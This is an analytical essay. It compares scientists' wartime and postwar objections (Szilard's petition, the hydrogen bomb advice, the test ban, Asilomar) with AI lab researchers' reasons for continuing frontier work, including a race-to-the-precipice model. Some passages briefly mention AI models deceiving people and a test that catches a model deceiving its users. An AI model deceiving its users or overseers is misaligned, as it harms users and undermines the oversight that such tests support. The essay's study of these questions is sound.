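| Request to Truman | Don't use the bomb "in the present phase of the war" | Don't use it unless Japan has refused detailed, published surrender terms, and then weigh the moral responsibilities |
| Signatures at the Met Lab | 59 | 70 |

Kirstein thinks the two versions differ mainly in tone, because the first also allowed for reconsidering the bomb if Japan refused reasonable terms. The body of the first version does allow for this, but its closing request has no such condition. Compton, by contrast, overstated the difference when he said that the first version called for outright rejection of the bomb.

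The milder wording weakened the final petition. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out surrender terms and promised Japanese soldiers that they could return home to peaceful lives. Japan's prime minister dismissed it two days later. Szilard could have argued that the terms weren't detailed enough, because the declaration didn't mention the bomb or the emperor's future. But Truman could have read the petition on 5 August and concluded that he had met its main condition.

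Szilard said that hardly any chemists signed the first draft of his petition. The chemists told him the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. About 20 of the 70 people who signed the final version worked in chemistry, so either the new wording persuaded some of them or Szilard had overstated how few signed the first draft.

At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists signed a version of Szilard's first draft with a new ending requesting convincing warnings that a new weapon would follow if Japan refused to surrender. Oak Ridge scientists also put 67 signatures to a text of their own, asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Gest, who worked at Oak Ridge and later found those 67 signatures in the National Archives, thought they were for Szilard's final petition, but Kirstein says that petition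 never circulated outside Chicago. According to an account Gest quotes, more people were ready to sign when the Army stopped the circulation at Oak Ridge, and a colonel "bawled out" the physicist Eugene Wigner for bringing a petition there.

Other scientists at Oak Ridge wanted to use the bomb at once. Two of them, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, circulated a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering security and claimed to speak especially for people with children fighting in the Pacific. They argued that every new weapon causes alarm and then becomes ordinary. In a separate letter to Compton, Parker added that the bomb would help tame Russia. Compton's memoir quotes another counter-petition, whose signers asked whether men risking their lives weren't entitled to the weapons the project had made for them. That is a serious objection to Szilard, because soldiers would have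 borne the risk of any delay and had no say in it.

### Los Alamos and Teller's letter

Szilard also sent the petition to Los Alamos. Kirstein writes that Oppenheimer blocked it because he thought scientists shouldn't try to influence such decisions. Gest found no sign of a formal ban, which Oppenheimer hardly needed as director, and says that he talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. But Oppenheimer was discouraging his staff from giving the kind of advice he had given less than three weeks earlier, when he signed the panel's recommendation to use the bomb.

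Teller explained his refusal in a letter to Szilard in early July. He had "no hope of clearing my conscience" because the work was so terrible that no protest would save the scientists' souls. He didn't believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought the only hope was to get rid of war. He thought people would have to learn how destructive the bomb was, and that using it in combat might be the best way to teach them. He also argued that scientists had no right to decide how to use the bomb just because they happened to have built it.

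Teller's last point, that the people as a whole should decide, is his best, and Szilard's covering letter contains the best reply to it. The public couldn't decide about a weapon they had never heard of, and if the scientists kept quiet, a handful of officials would decide. Signing the petition wouldn't have given scientists control over the bomb either, since it only asked the president to consider their view.

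Teller later said he regretted taking Oppenheimer's advice. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, found evidence that the two men had never disagreed. Teller's letter is consistent with this, but he showed it to Oppenheimer before sending it, so he may have written it partly to please him.

### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House. Franck and others would sign only if it went through official channels, and Szilard gave in, as he put it, "to my regret". Franck isn't among the 70 signers, so the concession doesn't seem to have won even his signature.

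The petition then passed through these hands:

- 19 July: Szilard gives it to Compton.
- 24 July: Compton sends it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, with the Oak Ridge papers and the poll, and urges him to be quick.
- 25 July: Nichols passes the papers to Groves and recommends forwarding them to the president.
- 1 August: Groves has a messenger take them to Stimson's office, where Harrison files them.
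- 6 August: The United States bombs Hiroshima while Truman is crossing the Atlantic on his way home from Potsdam.

Nichols wasn't sympathetic to Szilard. In the letter that Gest quotes, Nichols argued that forwarding the papers would help confine scientists to "proper channels". That was sensible advice, because people are more likely to use a channel that works. Groves kept the papers for a week anyway. He had drafted the order to drop the bomb, and the War Department issued it on the day he received the papers.

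No known document proves that Groves held the petition until it was too late, but he could have moved faster. His report on the July test had reached Stimson at Potsdam by courier within three days. Szilard's editors quote the official explanation, which Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave in 1946. He said that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that forwarding the papers would have served "no useful purpose", particularly as the president was abroad.

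### Why the attempts failed

| Attempt | Last known reader | Level of effect | Main reason it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bohr's approaches | Roosevelt and Churchill | Heard | They misunderstood the proposal, and Churchill distrusted Bohr |
| Szilard's visit | Byrnes | Heard | Byrnes hoped for the effect on Russia that Szilard feared |
| Franck Report | Harrison, who described it to Stimson | Heard | It came after the committee's recommendation, and scientists with more standing answered it |
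| Bard's memorandum | Truman, apparently | Heard | Bard dissented alone, after the committee had agreed |
| Met Lab poll | Harrison | Ignored | It travelled with the petition, and its wording suited both sides |
| Petitions | Harrison | Ignored | They depended on Groves, whose plans they opposed |

Bad timing explains the failures of June and July better than the earlier ones, since Bohr, Bush and Conant all raised their concerns in 1944, when there was plenty of time. Low standing wasn't always the obstacle either, since Marshall was America's most senior soldier. Knebel and Bailey found a more general reason in the files, which is that the Interim Committee started from the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Nothing in the papers shows Truman ever making a positive decision to use it. Groves compared him to "a little boy on a toboggan" who could only have said no. When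 a project will go ahead unless someone intervenes, the people running it can prevail without winning the argument, as long as they keep an objection from coming to a decision.

The objectors also had little to bargain with. None of these documents contains a threat to stop work, and by July such a threat from Chicago would have had little effect. Groves (1963) said in an interview that he had kept the Met Lab group on hand only in case the plutonium plant ran into trouble. The staff at Los Alamos could have delayed the bomb by stopping work, but Szilard's petition never circulated there.

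### What happened to the objectors

Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition circulated. On 4 July he wrote to ask Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann) what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in 1943. Cherwell's reply, printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), did not help Groves. Cherwell recalled that Szilard had been careful about security "to the point of brusqueness" and had refused to discuss one question because he now worked for the American government.

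Army files contain later lists that sort the petition's signers into "important" and "not important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein found evidence of continued monitoring but none of a purge. Many people left the project when the war ended, so the leaving dates alone don't show whether officials retaliated. Objecting didn't ruin everyone's career. Glenn Seaborg, who signed the Franck Report, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1961.

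Bohr lost his access to Roosevelt, though Bush and Groves agreed that he was unlikely to be indiscreet. Franck's committee could not publish its report until 1946. According to Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the Army required eight changes first. In the original, a censor inked out one whole sentence and reduced the bomb's claimed destructiveness from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

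Szilard tried to publish his petition in August 1945, and at first the Army's officer in Chicago didn't object. Then Groves had it classified as secret again. Szilard asked for the reason in writing and received a three-page letter, also stamped secret. The officer who wrote it guessed that Groves was worried readers might conclude that there had been dissension in the project, which could have slowed the work. The petition stayed secret until the late 1950s.

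## When did scientists' objections change what was built or who controlled it?

Szilard's petition failed in 1945, but five years earlier he had helped persuade American physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. After the war, scientists helped change who controlled atomic energy, where governments tested bombs and how biologists handled altered genes. But they lost an argument over the hydrogen bomb, even though they had the access to policymakers that Szilard had lacked.

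### Keeping fission secret

In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists to keep such results from Germany. His colleague Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" and said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. As Szilard remembered it, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

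Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how close Szilard came to getting physicists to keep their fission results secret. In March 1939 the group at Columbia University detected the extra neutrons released by fission. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, but Szilard and Edward Teller outnumbered him, so he deferred to them and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard's friends then won over Bohr, a rival laboratory in Washington and leading British physicists.

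Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact to withhold publication. They had already published their own evidence of the neutrons, doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. The Columbia scientists gave up on secrecy and published. In April the French team reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

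Szilard tried again in 1940, after the war began. He withheld his own paper on reactors and asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The measurement mattered because most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, sided with Szilard.

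That June the physicist Gregory Breit used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated sensitive papers privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so authors wouldn't lose credit. Within weeks, and with no government involvement, the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. By then German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

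Szilard and Breit changed the terms on which physicists published, but they weren't objecting to the bomb. Szilard wanted secrecy so that Germany wouldn't build one first, and he was pressing the government to fund chain-reaction research at the same time.

It is doubtful whether the secrecy hindered Germany. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured carbon's absorption and found it too high for a reactor. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which it had to get from Norway and never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020), by the physicist Bruce Cameron Reed, gives the usual view that Bothe's error forced this choice. Weart suggests that Fermi's unpublished figure could have corrected the error and conceivably changed the course of the war.

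Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They calculate that Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained between two and five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the graphites Fermi's team tested. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified boron as the main absorber within months. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Fermi's 1940 figure was too low, probably because of a flaw in his method. If he had published it, the Germans might have suspected impurities sooner, but they would still have lacked the coke.

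Reed has since changed his mind. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. They also point to a paper that Breit was too late to stop. In it, two Berkeley physicists reported in June 1940 that uranium bombarded with neutrons turns into a new element, which decays into a second, very long-lived one, later named plutonium. The physicists hadn't seen what this meant for fission, but German scientists read the paper and could work out that a reactor would produce material for a bomb. Germany still never started a bomb programme, so the paper's publication did the Allies little harm, and the secrets physicists kept may not have mattered much either.

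### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Teller was studying a bomb that would use the heat of a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that his first rough equations suggested the bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Physicists also worried about nitrogen in the air. If nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough heat to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction could spread around the world.

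Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the research. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled deciding that the work could go on only if the physicists could rule out such a disaster. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he wrote. Hans Bethe and others then redid the calculation more realistically.

The physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast hot electrons would radiate energy away. The fire could spread only if the heating was faster. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946 and found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even if nitrogen fused much more readily than anyone expected. The margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond what any planned bomb could produce, but a further cooling effect made up for the narrower margin. They still recommended more work, because the argument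 was complicated and had little experimental support.

This worry got the kind of hearing Franck and Szilard never got, partly because the people who raised it were also running the research. It was also a factual question that a few physicists could answer in weeks, without asking a general or a president to change policy. Nobody's war aims depended on the answer, and in 1942 the project had spent little of its money. Moral objections had none of these advantages. Teller drew the contrast himself in 1945, when he assured Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, not physics.

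On the scale of effects, the objection counts only as "heard", because the answer was reassuring and the work continued. The claim that Compton was willing to stop rests on his own later recollection. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he had set the limit at three chances in a million, but Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such odds. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that physicists knew before the first test that ignition was impossible.

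They were right, though weapons designers could make serious mistakes about fusion. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded in 1954 with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel.

### Who would control atomic energy?

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, to govern atomic research in peacetime. It would have created a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and set long prison sentences for security breaches. May's committee held a single day of hearings and prepared to approve it.

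Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, but many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were furious because they feared the Army would keep running their work and deciding what they could say. Protests forced a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. The scientists formed a federation, took turns lobbying in Washington, briefed senators on nuclear physics and enlisted churches, unions and women's groups. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill to create a full-time civilian commission. Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army the following January.

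The scientists' campaign helped put atomic work under a civilian commission, but the commission went on building atomic bombs. The scientists deserve much of the credit for keeping the May-Johnson bill from being rushed through, though they had powerful help. Truman's budget and legal advisers disliked the bill because it gave the president too little control over the commission, and some senators wanted to take the subject away from the military affairs committees. The scientists lost ground in 1946, after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Congress gave the military a formal liaison committee and kept severe secrecy rules, with a possible death sentence for passing secrets with intent to harm the United States.

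### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act also created a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, so its members no longer had to send petitions through a hostile general. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Fermi, Rabi and James Conant were members. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The commission asked for the committee's advice before Truman decided whether to pursue it.

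The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October, and they were unanimous. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he couldn't conclude that the country shouldn't go ahead. The committee thought a crash programme had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They objected that the bomb's power had no limit except the difficulty of delivering it, and that its use could not be confined to military targets. Their objection was not pacifist, since they wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

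The members disagreed about what to do if the Soviets went ahead. In the majority annex, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others said that the United States should never build the Super, and that if the Soviets used one, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but in their minority annex they made renunciation depend on other countries. They proposed that the United States invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because any country developing the bomb would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test.

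Fermi and Rabi's minority plan was better suited to an opponent nobody trusted. Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that if America didn't build the bomb, the Soviets wouldn't either. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity. The minority's plan would have worked only if the Soviets had accepted the pledge, but proposing it would have shown whether they were willing to.

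Galison and Bernstein also fault both groups for not properly explaining why they disagreed with each other, or why members who had supported slow research on the Super since 1947 now wanted to renounce it. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Nine days later he signed the majority annex, apparently because Conant had persuaded him.

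The committee's members went home after the meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while Strauss, Teller, Lawrence and McMahon lobbied for the Super. McMahon, who had sponsored civilian control, told Truman that there was no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. This is a serious objection to calling only the larger weapon evil. The committee's best answer was that the Super could grow without limit, whereas nobody would casually drop the 143 atomic bombs that McMahon estimated would equal one. The commissioners split three to two against the weapon. Strauss asked one of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, whether America could risk being without a bomb that the Soviets might build. Smyth wrote back, "I don't know".

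The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more certain, and told Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the bomb. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). In a letter that day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), he asked the commission to release no more official information about it. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

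The committee's advice was therefore heard and rejected. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that Truman never much doubted what he would decide. The weapon wasn't tested until November 1952, mostly because the 1949 design didn't work. Scientists could have slowed the work further by refusing to take part. Bethe turned down Teller's invitation to work on the bomb in October 1949, after a long talk with a friend about what a war fought with hydrogen bombs would do, but he and Fermi both worked on it after Truman's decision.

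York had directed a weapons laboratory, but in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he later judged the committee's advice basically correct. The government held this advice against Oppenheimer at his security hearing in 1954. Its lawyer read him the majority's sentence that a super bomb should never be produced, and Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him conceding that the sentence opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

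### The test ban

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test sickened Japanese fishermen and made testing a public issue. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth. Government science advisers, including George Kistiakowsky, who had worked at Los Alamos, studied how to detect secret tests, because neither side would have signed a treaty without a way to detect them.

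The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The United States moved all its testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Historians divide the credit for the treaty among scientists, a wider protest movement and the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The scientists' case was probably stronger because they could measure fallout in voters' own children.

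### Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. By 1973 new methods had made it easy to join DNA from different species, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks.

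Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, several of them leaders in the field, published a letter in the main journals asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved viruses that cause tumours. Nobody could enforce the request, but scientists seem to have complied.

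About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. After much argument, they agreed to match precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants.

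Berg and his colleagues briefly delayed some experiments and then changed the rules for the work. The feared epidemics never came, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years, so the pause may have prevented no harm. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the organisers kept control with scientists by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and commercial use. Still, the scientists paused before anyone was hurt and while they were unsure how dangerous the work was.

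### What the successes share

| Case | Channel | Leverage | Timing | Level of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Private letters and cables | Control of their own papers | After the French had begun publishing | Delayed some papers by weeks |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Journal editors | Control of what journals printed | Before America entered the war | Changed the terms of publication |
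| Atmospheric ignition | The project's own leaders | Compton's power to halt research | Three years before the first test | Heard |
| Atomic Energy Act | Congress and the public | Expertise and public attention | Before Congress voted | Changed who was in control |
| Hydrogen bomb advice | An official committee | Prestige | Three months before the decision | Heard |
| Test ban | Petitions and government advisers | Evidence of harm and methods of detection | After years of testing | Changed where countries tested |
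| Recombinant DNA | Journals and a conference | Control of the experiments, then of grants | Before any known accident | Delayed the work, then changed its terms |

None of these objectors stopped a technology. Those who won changes had asked for something that left governments or scientists most of what they wanted, such as civilian control of a weapons programme or safer laboratories for the same experiments. A modest request wasn't always enough, and Szilard's petition failed even though it asked Truman only to attach conditions to using the bomb. The General Advisory Committee asked for much more and also failed, despite objecting early and having excellent access to decision-makers.

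The successful objectors also had the power to act on their objections. Editors could refuse to print a paper, senators could vote against a bill, and biologists could leave an experiment undone. The contrast between 1945 and 1946 is the most telling, because many of the scientists who lost in July 1945 won a year later. By then the war was over, which helped, and they could speak publicly, so when the War Department ignored them they could go to Congress.

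Competition with an enemy played a different role in each case. Scientists kept fission research secret to help their side win a race, while the test ban restrained both sides at once. The biologists had rivals but no enemy. Only the committee's majority asked their country to hold back regardless of what its opponent did, and the government rejected their advice.

These few well-known cases can't show which condition matters most. Berg thought in 2008 that Asilomar would be hard to repeat, because most of the scientists there had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies.

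## What reasons do AI lab researchers give for continuing, and do they hold up?

Many AI researchers have publicly explained why they continue. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible companies. He said he does his own job because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

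Hubinger said less about his motives. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing, in the post where he put the chance of extinction above 10%, that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Those remarks explain his alarm but don't give his reason for staying.

Other reasons come from the statement that lab employees signed in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research enough that safety measures can keep up. Some signatories added comments, and a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the 70 that were public on 28 July. Some came from people who train the models. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's goal of building things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" without international controls.

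The most detailed explanation is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document setting out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't let Anthropic or its rivals try to build superintelligence. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

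### Is the risk low?

Researchers who think the danger is small have little need to justify continuing. A few signatories come close to this view. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Both still wanted a way to slow down. Marks says concern generally rises with seniority, though that is one insider's impression.

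The newest detailed estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| How fast AI progresses up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
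| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowly, so that AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapidly, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hubinger gave a higher chance to a worse event, everyone dying within a single decade. We can't tell from the panel whether his colleagues agree with him, because lab employees are probably a small minority of it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same panel, included 57 industry professionals among its 277 experts. The rest were computer scientists, economists and staff at policy think tanks.

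*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Lab staff may believe too readily in their own account of AI progress, or they may know more because they see models before the public does. The comments on the July statement give the second explanation some support. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade and is now at Google, wrote that progress keeps surprising her however often she revises her predictions.

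In surveys of AI researchers in general, the median respondent put the chance of something like extinction at about 5% in both 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them, the answers suggested that existential risk wasn't a major concern, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Both findings could be right, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance when asked and still worry mostly about other things. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though this is a view about policy rather than an estimate of risk.

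Some researchers object to the survey questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it didn't specify how extinction would happen. The lack of a mechanism is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to put the risk near zero.

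In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport rejects the fear of superintelligence altogether. If he is right, people who build ordinary AI products don't need an excuse. He thinks the fear still does damage, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about whom they hurt. He blames this attitude for the experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

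For anyone who takes extinction seriously, a "low" risk has to mean a very low one, because with about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The people working on the problem also don't claim to know how to make the risk low. Marks writes that the plan, insofar as there is one, is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors. Carlsmith, who spent much of 2025 working out the most promising plan he could, describes it as either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem, and says it is "nowhere near good enough".

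### Would a less careful rival get there first?

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. When Coxon resigned, he described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible (quoted in Nolan). Amodei makes a broader version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too.

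*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 point for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

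Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d* and chooses a safety level *s*. The team behind can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which would give it an average score of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its average score is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e*, a limit that rises with its lead and falls with enmity.

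Suppose company A leads company B by 0.3 and every company's enmity is 0.6. A can maintain a safety level of 0.5 (0.3/0.6), so the chance of disaster is 50%. Then a third company, C, enters because it thinks A is careless. If C overtakes A by only 0.12, it can maintain a safety level of just 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. C reduces the danger only if its lead over A is larger than A's lead over B was. With a lead of 0.45, it could maintain a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster would fall to 25%.

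C could also stay behind A without making things worse if it hardly minded losing. If it were 0.12 behind with an enmity of 0.2, it would cut corners only if A's safety level rose above 0.6, so A could stay at 0.5. But people who use the race argument think a rival's victory would be terrible, which is what high enmity means. In this model, a careful company that enters the race because of that belief also has a reason to stop being careful.

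The model leaves out much of what Amodei is counting on. Its teams can't copy one another's safety research, lose customers over an accident or persuade a government to set rules. It also assumes that a company will cut corners whenever doing so improves its expected result, though a company could refuse. These possibilities matter, but they have to make up for the extra pressure that another strong competitor creates. Carlsmith thinks they do in Anthropic's case, because he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits the comparison is tricky, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, and that he is less sure than he'd like to be.

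The argument about China has a similar difficulty. Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI and have a substantial lead in computing power. A long lead lets a careful leader slow down, but this lead belongs to several American companies that are racing one another, and none of them can use it alone. In an earlier essay quoted by Futurism, Amodei wrote that careful building is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. Among the July signatories, Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American labs could coordinate fairly easily and is more afraid of an arms race with China, while Michael Thiessen of Google points out that China has said it wants to collaborate on safety.

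*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people and doesn't make it a threat to others. This objection is too hasty, because a government can be dangerous both at home and abroad. But those who use the race argument should keep checking what the rival is doing. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after officials had learned that Germany was out of the race.

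### Does safety work have to happen inside the labs?

Carlsmith says a frontier company is unusually well placed to do safety research on the newest models and share the results, show the public examples of alarming behaviour, and support good regulation. Reducing the danger from inside was also Paul Christiano's reason for joining OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

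Amodei argues that researchers need strong models to study. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument for letting safety researchers use the best existing models, but it weakens the case for building better ones soon, because researchers still have so much to learn from current ones. Amodei partly accepts this, since he wants to slow progress but not halt it.

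Remmelt Ellen made the case against joining in a 2024 post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen argues that:

- models become more complex and more connected to the outside world faster than safety researchers can find ways to contain them
- techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products
- research on dangerous capabilities gives colleagues ideas for building them
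- managers can move safety staff to other work when competition gets tougher
- a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic capability researchers and to lobby politicians.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, disagreed. One of its staff replied that a job at a lab can be the best step for some people, even if the job is not in safety. The organisation also urged readers of its guide to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining a company that might do great harm. Ellen answered that people could click through to the job advertisements without seeing that advice.

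Another commenter argued that beliefs spread through an organisation, so a lab will be more cautious if some of its staff keep warning that AI could kill everyone. The commenter also expected insiders to speak out and give up their jobs when the danger became real. Ellen thought that would be too late. Hubinger's and Marks's posts partly bear out this prediction, since both men spoke out but kept their jobs.

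Ellen's objections show that safety work has downsides, but these vary with the job. Research that makes a chatbot more helpful mostly makes it easier to sell, whereas a test that catches a model deceiving its users could delay the model's release. Carlsmith says that by default a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company needs a specific reason to think her work will counteract the harm. He is also wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. This concession is important because the tests and warnings that matter most are likely to be expensive.

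Researchers may also have less need to be employed by a lab to study the best models. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own staff have. If this works, some researchers will be able to study its models without holding shares in the company or taking orders from it.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

The commenter who thought insiders would speak out also made the replaceability argument, that if you turn down a job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it. On this view, even capability work at a major lab is probably good for the world if the person doing it is worried about safety.

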